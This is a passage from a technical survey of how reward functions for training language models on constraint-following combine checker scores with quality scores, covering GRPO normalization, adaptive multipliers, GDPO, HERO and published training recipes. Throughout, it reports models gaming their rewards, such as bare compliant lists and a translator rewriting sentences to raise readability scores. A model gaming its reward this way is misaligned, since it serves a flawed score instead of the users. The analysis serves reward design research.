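A compromise is to give every response the average mark and add the quality bonus only when a response meets every constraint. This requires removing the penalty for poor quality. Otherwise, a poor answer that met all five constraints would receive 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, while an equally poor answer that met four would avoid the penalty and receive 0.8, so the model could get a higher reward by breaking a constraint.

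When the two rewards are multiplied, partial credit for constraints scales the quality score instead of gating it. A response rated 9 out of 10 that meets one constraint of five receives 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, less than the 0.3 for a response rated 3 that meets all five. If the first response meets two constraints, it receives 0.36, which is more than the second.

### Letting training set the weight

In all five rules, the developer decides in advance how much a broken constraint should cost, without knowing what pass rate will result. Constrained optimization works the other way round. The developer chooses a target pass rate *τ*, and training finds the cost that achieves it:

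maximize the average of *q*/10, subject to an average *V* of at least *τ*

The usual method rewards each response with *q*/10 + *λV*. The multiplier *λ* is a number that training adjusts after each batch:

new *λ* = max(0, *λ* + *η*(*τ* − pass rate))

where *η* sets the size of the adjustment. For any given *λ*, the reward is equivalent to a weighted sum with *w* = *λ* / (1 + *λ*).

Suppose the target is 0.9, *η* is 0.1 and *λ* starts at 0. At first only quality counts, so the overlong recipe C earns the highest reward. If half the responses pass, each update adds 0.1 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.04 to *λ*. After 15 such updates *λ* is 0.6, and B and C earn the same reward. After 25 it is 1, which gives the two rewards equal weight. When more than 90% of responses pass, *λ* shrinks and quality counts for more again.

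Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018) developed a method of this kind for simulated robots in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*. In one set of experiments, six robots had to move while keeping the average torque on their motors below 25%. In comparison runs with fixed penalties, no single coefficient worked for all six robots. A coefficient of 0.1 left the swimming robot at 32.8% torque. The same coefficient held the HalfCheetah robot to 13.9%, but its reward was −0.4, so it had practically stopped making progress.

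With the adaptive multiplier, the swimmer used 24% torque and earned a reward of 72.7, compared with 16.5 under the fixed coefficient. HalfCheetah earned 1,547 but slightly exceeded the limit, at 26.7%. A two-legged walker earned only 592 with the adaptive multiplier, while the fixed coefficient of 0.1 gave it 824 and kept it within the limit. But developers have to find a suitable fixed coefficient for each robot by trial and error. A weight for constraint checkers may transfer just as badly between models or sets of prompts.

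*HIPO* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is the closest application to language models. Its constraint is compliance with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to the model, and its objective is how well the response serves the user. An LLM judge scores the two separately, seeing only the relevant part of the prompt each time. *HIPO* reports improvements in both scores on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. But because the compliance score comes from a judge, the experiment doesn't show how the method works with a checker that an empty response can easily satisfy.

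In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of combining rewards on a driving task. The overall score multiplies pass-or-fail marks for safety rules by an average of softer measures such as progress along the route. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO and tested it on difficult recorded scenes. Each figure is out of 1. All the runs with weights or multipliers standardized the rewards separately before combining them.

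| Training reward | Stayed on the drivable area | Progress | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.789 | 0.836 | 0.651 |
| Product (the overall score itself) | 0.800 | 0.944 | 0.612 |
| Sum with equal weights | 0.661 | 0.954 | 0.490 |
| Sum with hand-tuned weights | 0.765 | 0.890 | 0.623 |
| Adaptive multipliers | 0.928 | 0.796 | 0.774 |

With equal weights, the model made more progress but left the drivable area more often. The multipliers increased the penalty for leaving it, which improved compliance but somewhat reduced progress. Training on the product lowered the same score that served as the reward. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to lost information, because one violation sets the reward to 0 and the algorithm can't distinguish a nearly safe drive from a reckless one.

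This is a warning about the product rule, but writing under constraints differs from driving. The driving rules were the same in every scene, and a 99% compliance target was reasonable. Each instruction-following prompt has its own constraints, and some are very hard to satisfy. On prompts as difficult as IFBench's, a model might never reach even a 90% target. The multiplier would then keep growing until quality hardly counted, as in checker-only training. Tessler and colleagues cap the multiplier, but the developer then has to choose the cap.

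The multiplier also adds a second learning process, which may not settle. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that such training can oscillate, and describes controllers that reduce overshoot by also responding to how fast the violation rate is changing. In the tiramisu example, the model might write long recipes while *λ* is small, switch to bare lists after *λ* has risen too far, and switch back as *λ* falls. The path can be smoother, as in a language-model run in *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), where the multiplier rose while the model exceeded its limit on harmful output and fell once the model was within the limit.

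A target pass rate applies to the average, so the model can meet it by passing easy prompts and ignoring hard constraints. It also doesn't rule out literal compliance. Response B counts as a full pass, and its advantage in the four-response group is positive whenever *λ* exceeds 0.5.

A developer who is mainly worried about empty answers could instead maximize the pass rate subject to a minimum average quality. Girgis and colleagues do something similar with school mathematics problems, rewarding short solutions and making correctness a constraint so that the model can't save words by giving wrong answers. With constraint checkers, the minimum could be the starting model's average quality, so that the weight on quality would start to rise as soon as the trained model's average dropped below it.

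*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes a reward in which some objectives have fixed weights and each constrained objective has its own adaptive multiplier. A developer could use this to set a minimum for quality and a separate target for each type of constraint, so that a high pass rate on comma bans could not offset a low one on word limits.

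## How normalizing within a group changes the balance

A developer who weights the checker at 0.9 and the quality score at 0.1 presumably wants quality to matter little. GRPO can undo this weighting because it divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Any group whose rewards differ at all therefore ends up with advantages of the same typical size, even if only the quality score caused the differences.

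### When every response passes

Suppose all four responses to the tiramisu prompt are under 200 words. Under the weighted sum, response *i* earns

*r*ᵢ = *w* + (1 − *w*)*q*ᵢ/10

The first term is the same for all four, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. The factor (1 − *w*)/10 scales the differences and the standard deviation equally, so it disappears in the division:

*A*ᵢ = (*q*ᵢ − mean of *q*) / (standard deviation of *q*)

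Neither the checker's weight nor the size of the quality differences affects this group. The table shows two all-pass groups with *w* = 0.9.

| Quality ratings | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 5, 5, 8 | 0.92, 0.95, 0.95, 0.98 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |
| 8.0, 8.1, 8.1, 8.2 | 0.980, 0.981, 0.981, 0.982 | −1.41, 0, 0, +1.41 |

The replies in the first group range from nearly useless to a good recipe, and the model should learn from that difference. The second group contains four recipes of about equal merit, and a gap of 0.2 points may well be noise in the ratings. Training still changes the model equally strongly in response to both groups. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues call this low-variance amplification, and only the tiny constant in the denominator limits it.

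The product and the gate behave the same way, because normalizing removes a constant *V* from them too. The threshold bonus behaves differently. If all four responses pass and score above 7, each earns 2 and every advantage is 0, so recipes rated 8.0 and 8.2 count as equal. But ratings of 7.0 and 7.1 still produce a full-strength difference, because they fall on either side of the cut-off.

A single failure in a group restores most of the checker's influence. The next table assumes groups of eight responses, equal weights, and quality ratings that have a standard deviation of one point and are unrelated to whether a response passes.

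| Responses that pass | Advantage gained by passing | Advantage gained per quality point |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 8 | 1.96 | 0.20 |
| 7 of 8 | 2.89 | 0.29 |
| 8 of 8 | no failures to compare with | 1.00 |

In the mixed groups, a pass is worth ten quality points, as the weights specify. But a quality point counts about three and a half times as much in a group with no failures as in a group with one failure.

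Groups in which every response passes also become more common as the model improves. For groups of eight, their share rises from 0.4% at a 50% pass rate to 92% at a 99% pass rate. As the model learns to satisfy its constraints, training on a combined reward becomes training on the quality score. This is useful while some passing responses are still bare lists of ingredients, but it means the later part of a run optimizes hard for the score from a flawed judge or reward model. If this makes the recipes too long, some responses fail again and the checker again affects training.

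Because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, four bare lists can also get the same advantages as four excellent recipes. Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues, who used checkers alone, add an absolute term to the usual advantage. The term is 2√*n* × (fraction of constraints satisfied − 0.5), where *n* is the number of constraints, and it has a weight of 0.2. On their own test prompts, this raised the share of responses that met every constraint from 29.0% to 32.6% for Gemma-2-2B, but only from 24.8% to 24.9% for Llama-3.2-3B. On a prompt with four constraints, the term would add 0.4 to the advantage of every fully compliant response, including a bare list, so it could make the problem of literal compliance worse.

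### When every response fails

When the reward is gated on passing the constraints, the model learns nothing from a group in which every response fails. At a 2% pass rate, this happens in 85% of groups of eight. The model therefore learns least from the constraints it most needs to practise, even if some responses miss by a single word.

The dynamic sampling in *DAPO* replaces groups whose responses all get the same reward. *MR-IQA-2* (2026), which trains models to rate image quality, reports that 15.75% of its GRPO groups were like this. Dynamic sampling removed them all and slightly improved accuracy. But it needed about 1.87 times as many responses and made each pass through the data 40% slower, and the developers went back to plain GRPO.

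Hard prompts require the most sampling. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) considers a version that keeps sampling one prompt until it has both a pass and a failure. With pass rate *p*, this takes an average of 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)) − 1 responses, which is 3 at a pass rate of 50%, 10 at 10% and 100 at 1%.

If the algorithm moves on to other prompts instead, it mostly skips the hard ones. *Reinforce-Ada* (2025) makes this objection and proposes sampling more responses to hard prompts. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) points out that filtering also makes training mostly teach the model to avoid the wrong responses it has seen, rather than to repeat the right ones. On a hard prompt, a wrong response usually belongs to an all-fail group, where its advantage is 0. Once the filter removes those groups, the average advantage of the remaining wrong responses is much more negative, while the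 average for the rare right ones stays about the same.

With a combined reward, the developer must also decide whether to filter groups by variation in the total reward or in the checker's marks. When every answer in a group passes the checker, the marks are identical but the quality scores usually differ. Filtering on the total reward keeps such a group, and the quality score still comes to dominate the updates as training goes on. Filtering on the checker's marks drops the group, which prevents this but also discards the comparisons between good and bad compliant answers.

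Graded constraint scores provide a signal without discarding anything. Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeIF*, measure how far a response is from satisfying a constraint. If *d* is the distance from the permitted range and *s* is the scale of that range, the score is

*g* = e^(−3*d*/*s*)

With a scale of 200 for the word limit, a 210-word response scores 0.86, a 240-word response 0.55 and a 400-word response 0.05. The model can now learn from score differences within a group even when every response in it fails. For constraints that apply to several parts of a response, such as every paragraph, the method takes the geometric mean of the parts' scores. Grading adds little for a yes-or-no condition, such as closing with the words "Buon appetito", because it has no near misses.

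If a response meets *m* of *n* constraints, its reward is *m* plus the average partial credit *g* for the broken ones, all divided by *n*. That average is always less than 1, so partial credit can never outweigh fully meeting another constraint. An LLM judge takes the measurements by writing a short program for each response, running it and reading the counts. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, this method agreed with human labels on 93.5% of constraints, compared with 86.0% for fixed rules.

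Wen and colleagues trained two models with three kinds of reward on the same prompts. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which a response met every constraint.

| Reward | Qwen3-4B, IFBench | Qwen3-4B, own test | Qwen3-8B, IFBench | Qwen3-8B, own test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 29.7 | 5.2 | 31.0 | 7.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 47.7 | 10.5 | 45.7 | 14.2 |
| Fraction satisfied | 48.0 | 12.8 | 51.0 | 17.7 |
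| Graded | 49.7 | 15.3 | 53.7 | 19.6 |

Grading improved the results in every column, but by only two or three points over the fraction of constraints satisfied. Scores on mathematics, science and general knowledge stayed within about a point of the starting models', but neither those tests nor the graded score measures how well a constrained response answers its request. For example, the 230-word history of tiramisu gets a graded score of 0.64, higher than the 240-word recipe's 0.55, because the history is ten words closer to the limit.

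### Normalizing each reward separately

GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also exaggerate a near-tie between two kinds of response. Suppose a group contains two bare lists (pass, quality 3) and two overlong recipes (fail, quality 9). With a checker weight of 0.40, the rewards are 0.58 for each list and 0.54 for each recipe. With a weight of 0.35, they are 0.545 and 0.585. GRPO turns the first gap into advantages of +1 for the lists and −1 for the recipes, and the second into the reverse. The standard deviation is small in both cases because the lists' higher checker score nearly offsets the recipes' higher quality score.

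When the parts of a reward don't cancel, the part that varies most has the most influence on the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, prove that if the rewards are unrelated and the group is very large, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total reward. They trained Llama-3.2-3B to translate English into Japanese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. The readability score varied more, and GRPO raised it from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model rewrote a sentence in simpler English instead of translating it and got a near-perfect readability score. GPT-4o mini preferred the trained model's translations to the starting model's only 35.6% of the time. This rose to 68.8% when the researchers normalized each score separately before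 adding them.

GDPO (Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization), which Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) introduced in *GDPO*, builds on the same idea. It has three steps:

1. For each reward separately, subtract the group's mean and divide by the group's standard deviation.
2. Multiply each result by that reward's weight and add the results.
3. Subtract the mean of these sums over the whole training batch, and divide by their standard deviation over the batch.

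The third step stops the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, some of Liu and colleagues' runs failed to converge.

The next table compares two groups of two responses. The checker and the judge each give a score of 0 or 1, and the two scores have equal weight. The GDPO figures are from before the batch step.

| Responses compared | Checker | Judge | Sum | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
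|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good recipe, overlong history | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | +1, −1 | +2, −2 |
| Bare list, overlong history | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |

GRPO reinforces the bare list as strongly as the good recipe, while GDPO reinforces it half as strongly. GDPO is better but still rewards literal compliance.

With equal weights, GDPO makes a pass worth as many quality points as the standard deviation of *q* divided by that of *V*. In the original tiramisu group (A to D), this is 3.04 / 0.5, or about 6 points instead of the 10 under GRPO. The bare list and the overlong recipe are then almost equal, at +0.18 and +0.15. If that group's quality ratings had a standard deviation of only half a point, a pass would be worth one point. A pass is worth more when passes are very rare. Its value therefore changes from group to group, and the developer doesn't choose it directly. For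 a similar reason, *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly.

GDPO applies the weights after the first normalization, so they still have some effect in groups where every response passes. With weights of 0.9 for the checker and 0.1 for the quality score, the advantages in an all-pass group have a standard deviation of 0.1 before the batch step, compared with about 0.9 in a mixed group. The batch step then scales up all the advantages, and it does so more as mixed groups become rarer. For groups of eight, the standard deviation in an all-pass group after this step is about 0.15 at a 90% pass rate, 0.37 at 99% and 1 when every response passes. GDPO therefore delays the point at which the quality score dominates but doesn't prevent it, and it still magnifies trivial differences within each group.

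### GDPO's results and conditional rewards

Liu and colleagues first tested GDPO on tool calling, where a model has to call the right software functions in a set format. Over five runs with Qwen2.5-1.5B, average accuracy was 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. The average share of responses in the correct format was 80.7% with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. The gains on the 3B model were smaller. Liu and colleagues also tried the simplest remedy, GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. Accuracy was 29.3%, and the model never learned the format.

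Their mathematics experiment is closer to constraint-following. One reward checked that a solution was at most 4,000 tokens long, and the other checked that the final answer was correct. Both algorithms reached nearly the maximum length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness fell, then recovered better under GDPO.

Lowering the weight on length did little to change this. Cutting it from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong solutions on AIME, a set of competition problems, by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. Making one reward conditional on the other worked better. In the conditional version, a solution earned the length reward only if its answer was also correct. These are the AIME results for DeepSeek-R1-7B:

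| Training | Correct (%) | Over 4,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 55.4 | 85.6 |
| GRPO, independent length reward | 50.2 | 2.1 |
| GDPO, independent length reward | 53.1 | 0.2 |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3 | 29.2 |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7 | 12.3 |

With independent rewards, both algorithms left the model less accurate than it started. Only GDPO with the conditional reward improved on the starting model, but it allowed more overlong solutions. This condition is the reverse of a gate, which rewards quality only when the constraint is met. In constraint-following, the equivalent would be to reward a correct word count only when the recipe is good.

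Later comparisons disagree about how much GDPO helps. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) used it to train an image-captioning model on three judge-based scores, one of which dropped to 0 if the caption was too short or too long. On a test of accuracy and completeness, the model scored 43.3 before training, 52.0 after training with GDPO, and 38.0 after training with GRPO. But in *CorrGRPO*, Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) found that the two methods' average scores on programming problems were within 0.2 points of each other for three of four model sizes, and GDPO led by 1.6 points on the largest.

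Hu and colleagues propose a different denominator, the square root of the sum of all the correlations between rewards. They count each reward's correlation with itself as 1, or as 0 if that reward is constant in the group. In an all-pass group only the quality score varies, so the denominator is 1 and the differences keep their original size. The four similar recipes rated 8.0 to 8.2 would get advantages between −0.001 and +0.001 instead of −1.41 and +1.41. This follows the written weights much more closely, but if the developer gives quality a small weight, the model would learn little from all-pass groups. Their method had the best average at every model size, but they didn't test it on output constraints.

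### Confining the quality score to a band

HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), described by Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, uses a reward model to rank responses only among those with the same checker result. It separates the passing responses from the failing ones and rescales the reward-model scores in each set to fill a narrow band, which Tao and colleagues call stratified normalization. With the usual setting for easily checked problems, failing responses receive between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing ones between 0.95 and 1.05, so a failing response can't outscore a passing one, however high its reward-model score.

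The experiments used mathematical reasoning problems with reference answers, not output constraints. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B-Base after training on 2,000 problems whose answers a program could check. The second column averages scores on two tests whose answers are hard for a program to check, so GPT-4o compared the model's answers with the reference answers.

| Training reward | Easily checked tests | Hard-to-check tests |
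|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 56.4 | 54.6 |
| Checker alone | 58.3 | 57.1 |
| HERO | 62.0 | 66.3 |

The best of three weighted sums scored 58.7 on the easily checked tests, hardly better than the checker alone. Part of HERO's lead comes from a second component, which gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely. Without it, HERO still scored 60.8. (The published formula applies this weight to the rewards, where GRPO's usual division would cancel it, so it needs to act on the advantages to have any effect.)

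The band limits the reward model only in mixed groups. In a unanimous group, GRPO divides out the band's width, and the four similar recipes again get advantages from −1.41 to +1.41. This gives HERO something to learn from when every response fails, and Tao and colleagues found that ranking the failures mattered more than ranking the passes. That makes sense in their setting, because mathematics checkers often reject correct answers in an unusual format. On a set of difficult cases, one widely used checker recognized only 38.6% of the correct answers, and a reward model can recover some of the rest. A word counter makes few such mistakes, and a 240-word recipe that it rejects is in fact too long.

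A response can also pass a constraint check without being good, whereas a solution that passes a mathematics check has usually answered the question. Rewarding every pass almost equally therefore does little harm in mathematics, but in the original tiramisu group, HERO's narrow bands would give the bare list an advantage of +0.90, only slightly below the good recipe's +1.09.

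## Published recipes that put both scores in one reward

Most published rewards for constraint-following combine the two scores with a simple threshold bonus, gate or weighted sum. The models all followed constraints better after training. It is less clear whether the quality score kept answer quality from falling, because few experiments include a matching run without it.

### A threshold bonus on Tülu 3

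Pyatkin and colleagues proposed their threshold bonus because models trained on checkers alone sometimes prioritized the constraint over the rest of the instruction. Each response starts with a reward of *V*, the sum of its constraint marks. If it meets at least one constraint, it earns *V* + 1 when its reward-model score is above 7 and *V* − 0.5 otherwise. If it meets none, its reward stays at *V*. The scores came from an openly available 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 reward model, whose average score was about 7.

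But average scores can vary widely between prompts. If the passing responses to a prompt all score between 8 and 11, or all between 2 and 5, the bonus can't separate the good ones from the poor ones. A separate cut-off for each prompt, such as the mean score of the starting model's responses to it, would avoid this.

The table compares the result with the three models described earlier.

| 8B model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
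|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (after DPO) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Checker only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Checker with threshold bonus | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |
| Released Tülu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |

With the bonus, the model lost 1.9 points on AlpacaEval 2, about a sixth of what the checker-only model lost. But it gained less than half as much as the checker-only model on IFEval and a quarter as much on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues describe its instruction following as slightly lower than the checker-only model's, which understates the 14.6-point gap on IFBench.

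The comparison isn't controlled, because the runs differed in more than the reward. The run with the bonus lasted 1,100 steps and sampled 8 responses per prompt, while the main set-up used about 2,000 steps and 16 responses. Fewer steps and fewer responses could each limit progress on hard constraints. If a model meets a constraint 5% of the time, all the responses in a group of 8 fail 66% of the time, compared with 44% for a group of 16. A shorter run also leaves less time for answers to get worse, with or without a bonus.

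To compare GRPO with DPO, Pyatkin and colleagues also trained the same starting model with GRPO and checkers alone, on a different set of 31,751 prompts. It scored 89.7 on IFEval but only 30.6 on IFBench, almost the same as the model with the bonus. The set-up therefore matters a lot, and the bonus model's low IFBench score may have little to do with the reward model. An AlpacaEval 2 score for this run would make a better comparison than the one in the table.

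The released Tülu 3 model, which was trained without a quality bonus on the constraint prompts and stopped early, raises another doubt about the bonus. It scored 2.9 points higher on AlpacaEval 2 than the model with the bonus and 1.1 points lower on IFBench, a difference of about three prompts out of 300. The model with the bonus scored 3.7 points higher on IFEval, but its training had included IFEval's constraint types. On these figures, stopping early protected answer quality at least as well as the bonus did.

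A fair test would compare answer quality at equal levels of constraint satisfaction, using copies of the model saved throughout two otherwise identical runs, one with the bonus and one without. Yoon and colleagues have since rerun a version of the threshold bonus with LLM judges to compare it with their likelihood-based reward.

### Nemotron-Cascade's preference training

In December 2025 NVIDIA released Nemotron-Cascade, a family of models built on Qwen3 base models. The 8B and 14B thinking models always write a reasoning trace before they answer. A second 8B model, called unified, can answer with or without one.

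Wang, Lee and colleagues trained each model in stages. They first fine-tuned it on example answers, then used GRPO with a reward model's score as the only reward apart from a penalty for mixing languages. After this preference training, they trained it on constraints, then on mathematics and code.

Their reward model has 72 billion parameters, nine times the size of the 8B models it scored. They chose this size after training a separate 7B policy with reward models of different sizes. With a 7B reward model, the policy raised its score mainly by writing longer responses, while response lengths were much more stable with the 72B model. Training with the 7B reward model also tended to collapse, and the best result before the collapse came at step 350. Averaging the loss within each response and then squashing the rewards into a fixed range moved the best result to step 950. Training with the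 72B reward model was stable without these measures.

Some of the reward model's 82,000 preference pairs target literal compliance with the prompt. To make them, the developers used a language model to rewrite a prompt so that it was slightly off-topic, then had a stronger model answer the rewritten version. They labeled that answer as the worse response and a weaker model's good answer to the original prompt as the better one. A reward model trained on such pairs should penalize responses that read well but miss the request.

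For the 8B thinking model, preference training raised Arena-Hard by 18.2 points but lowered IFEval by 20.8. The reverse happened to Tülu 3, where training on the checker alone improved constraint satisfaction but made answers worse. Wang, Lee and colleagues attribute the IFEval drop mainly to the overlap in meaning between their training prompts and IFEval's. They add that the qualities people prefer in a response can conflict with strict constraints. IFBench rose by 0.7 points, but the model started at only 23.2 there, so its score had less room to fall.

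### The gate and its results

The team then found in early experiments that using the checker alone as the reward lowered Arena-Hard scores. For the thinking models, they therefore used the gate, which gives 0 to a response that breaks any constraint and 1 plus a bonus to one that meets them all. The bonus is the sigmoid of *z*, the reward-model score standardized within the group.

The sigmoid keeps the bonus between 0 and 1, the same range as the checker's mark, so a negative raw score can't push a passing response below a failing one.

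The sigmoid alone would turn raw scores of 7 and 9 into 0.9991 and 0.9999, so the bonus would barely distinguish the two responses, even though the reward model gives the second an 88% chance of being preferred. Subtracting the group's mean moves the scores to the steep part of the curve. If these were the only two responses in the group, their standardized scores would be −1 and +1, and their bonuses would be 0.27 and 0.73.

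Standardizing also limits the effect of one extreme score. In a group of eight, the largest possible *z* is about 2.6, which gives a bonus of 0.93. A response gets this bonus if it beats seven equally rated responses, whether by 1 point or 100.

The developers trained first on prompts with up to ten constraints from IFEval's types, then on Pyatkin and colleagues' training constraint types. They sampled eight responses per prompt, used no KL penalty, and filtered out prompts that gave no training signal. The next table gives the scores after each stage. The unified model's IFEval scores come from answers without a reasoning trace, and its other scores come from answers with one.

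| Model | Stage | Arena-Hard | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B thinking | After fine-tuning | 71.7 | 66.3 | 23.2 |
| | After preference training | 89.9 | 45.5 | 23.9 |
| | After constraint training with the gate | 86.3 | 83.3 | 42.1 |
| 14B thinking | After fine-tuning | 76.9 | 69.8 | 24.3 |
| | After preference training | 93.1 | 56.2 | 25.6 |
| | After constraint training with the gate | 90.2 | 81.3 | 40.4 |
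| 8B unified | After fine-tuning | 70.0 | 70.8 | 21.2 |
| | After preference training | 90.1 | 50.1 | 24.5 |
| | After constraint training, apparently with the checker alone | 88.0 | 90.4 | 40.5 |

With the gate, the 8B thinking model gained 37.8 points on IFEval and 18.2 on IFBench, and lost 3.6 on Arena-Hard. The 14B model gained 25.1 and 14.8 points and lost 2.9. More than half of each IFEval gain recovered points lost in preference training, so the net gains over the fine-tuned models were 17.0 points for the 8B model and 11.5 for the 14B model. Preference training had not lowered IFBench scores, and almost all the improvement on that benchmark came from the constraint stage.

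Constraint training also shortened the reasoning traces and slightly lowered some reasoning scores. For example, the 8B thinking model's score on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition fell from 75.1 to 72.3. Later stages of training more than recovered that loss, but the model's Arena-Hard score never returned to its earlier peak and finished at 85.8.

### What the unified model adds

The unified model is the closest thing to a comparison. Wang, Lee and colleagues gave it preference training in both modes but constraint training only in non-thinking mode, where it answers without a reasoning trace. They present the gate as another approach, for the thinking models. This implies that the unified model's reward was the checker alone, though they don't say so outright.

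Even so, the unified model lost only 2.1 points on Arena-Hard, less than either thinking model. With reasoning switched on, it scored 85.3 on IFEval, compared with 83.3 for the 8B thinking model trained with the gate, but its IFBench score was 1.6 points lower. Wang, Lee and colleagues suggest that after preference training, a model is much less likely to write poor responses in non-thinking mode, so the checker has fewer of them to reward.

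The loss may look small only because the Arena-Hard score comes from the thinking mode, while constraint training took place in the non-thinking mode. If the model had learned to write empty but compliant responses when not using a reasoning trace, this test might have missed it. The unified 8B model also trained on constraints for about 3,000 steps, while the thinking 8B model trained for about 800 and could write longer responses in its second stage.

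There is therefore no proof that the gate protected the thinking models' answers. The developers give no figure for the early experiments with the checker alone, so there is no baseline for the losses of 3.6 and 2.9 points. Some loss also seems to occur when a model trains on other tasks without a preference reward. In the mathematics stage, which rewarded correct answers and penalized mixed languages, the 8B thinking model lost another 2.3 points on Arena-Hard. The 3.6-point loss under the gate was larger, even though the reward still included the reward model's score.

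The missing experiment is to train the 8B thinking model from the same preference-trained copy, with and without the bonus. It would also need a different measure of quality, because Arena-Hard, like AlpacaEval 2, consists of ordinary requests and doesn't measure the quality of constrained responses such as the tiramisu recipe under 200 words.

### RewardAgent and other weighted sums

RewardAgent, the system that Peng and colleagues introduced in February 2025, uses a weighted sum without a gate:

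reward = *λ* × reward-model score + *w*₁ × factuality score + *w*₂ × fraction of constraints satisfied

Peng and colleagues set all three weights to 1.0. A language model first uses the prompt to select which of the two checks to run, so the reward for a prompt without constraints would normally have no constraint term.

They used this reward to choose preference pairs for DPO, not for online reinforcement learning. They sampled eight responses from a 7B model to each of 20,000 prompts, scored them, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. They repeated this with the reward model ArmoRM alone, so the comparison directly tests the effect of adding the two checks. This test used a version of RewardAgent that ran on small open models. CELLO tests complex instructions, TriviaQA tests factual knowledge, and MT-Bench uses an LLM judge to rate general quality out of 10.

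| Pairs chosen by | IFEval | CELLO | TriviaQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO (starting model) | 43.3 | 51.5 | 54.8 | 5.2 |
| ArmoRM alone | 52.7 | 58.1 | 51.6 | 6.0 |
| RewardAgent | 58.2 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 6.1 |

The checks improved constraint-following and factual accuracy without lowering judged quality. The benefit was smaller when the pairs came from UltraFeedback, an existing collection of other models' responses. With those pairs, using RewardAgent instead of ArmoRM raised IFEval from 58.6 to 59.4 but lowered CELLO from 60.8 to 60.1 and MT-Bench from 6.0 to 5.8.

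Peng and colleagues also replaced the generated checkers with a language model that scored the response directly. This lowered the accuracy of the stronger version of RewardAgent on their 444 response pairs from 75.5% to 60.4%. Replacing the factuality check in the same way lowered it only to 73.6%. So for constraints, the gain came from running a program and not just from adding another score to the sum.

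These experiments show the effect of adding a checker to a reward model, whereas the Tülu and Nemotron-Cascade developers faced the question of what a reward model adds to a checker. DPO on a fixed set of pairs also gives the model being trained less opportunity to exploit a flawed score, because it never receives a reward for new responses during training.

*SciIF* (2026) applies a weighted sum to scientific questions, with a weight of 0.7 for constraint compliance and 0.3 for a correct final answer. Compliance is itself a weighted average over groups of constraints, so that more serious ones can count for more. A wrong answer that meets every constraint earns 0.7. If *c* is the compliance score of a correct answer, it earns more than this when

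0.7*c* + 0.3 > 0.7, so *c* > 4/7, or about 57%

A correct answer that meets half the constraints therefore scores lower than a wrong answer that meets them all. With these weights, the model can get most of the reward without solving the problem.

A developer can avoid a separate quality score by turning the request into a list of constraints. *LIFT* (2026) does this for tasks in which the model drafts a document. It criticizes Pyatkin and colleagues' bonus because a general reward model doesn't distinguish obeying the checkable constraints from carrying out the requested task. Most of the items in *LIFT*'s reward concern the document's content, so a response that meets every formatting constraint but contains no meaningful document receives almost no reward. *LIFT* hypothesizes that this protects against reward hacking. The protection depends on whether the list covers what makes a document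 good, since qualities that no item mentions add nothing to the reward.

Larger developers also combine several signals. *GLM-4.5* (2025), a report on an open model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes instruction-following training that uses fixed rules, a reward model and a critique model. It credits the combination with reducing reward hacking. The evidence is a training curve in which the score on SysBench, a test of how well models follow system prompts, rises with the reward. The curve shows that the model was learning to follow instructions, but training with only a checker can produce a similar curve while the answers get worse.

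*GLM-5* (2026), which describes the successor model, also reports a mix of rules and learned reward models. Training also uses responses by human experts as examples of good style, because training only on model-written responses tends to produce verbose and formulaic text. A reward model trained on machine-written text may not penalize those habits, so giving the quality score more weight might not fix them.

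### Rewarding the reasoning in ImpRIF

Some constraints require reasoning before a model can even tell what they are. For example, a prompt might ask for as many paragraphs as a cube has faces. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ImpRIF*, generated thousands of such prompts, each with a program to check the result and a record of the reasoning steps. They trained Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, first by fine-tuning and then with GRPO on 11,167 prompts. The reward has three terms:

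reward = *R* + max(0, *R* − *R**) + 0.2 × (0.5 × logic score + 0.5 × correctness score)

*R* is the fraction of constraints satisfied. In multi-turn conversations, it also counts rubric items that an LLM judge marks as met, each with the same weight as a constraint. *R** is the score of a stronger model's answer to the same prompt. For the last term, GPT-5 compares the model's reasoning with the recorded steps and gives two scores between 0 and 1.

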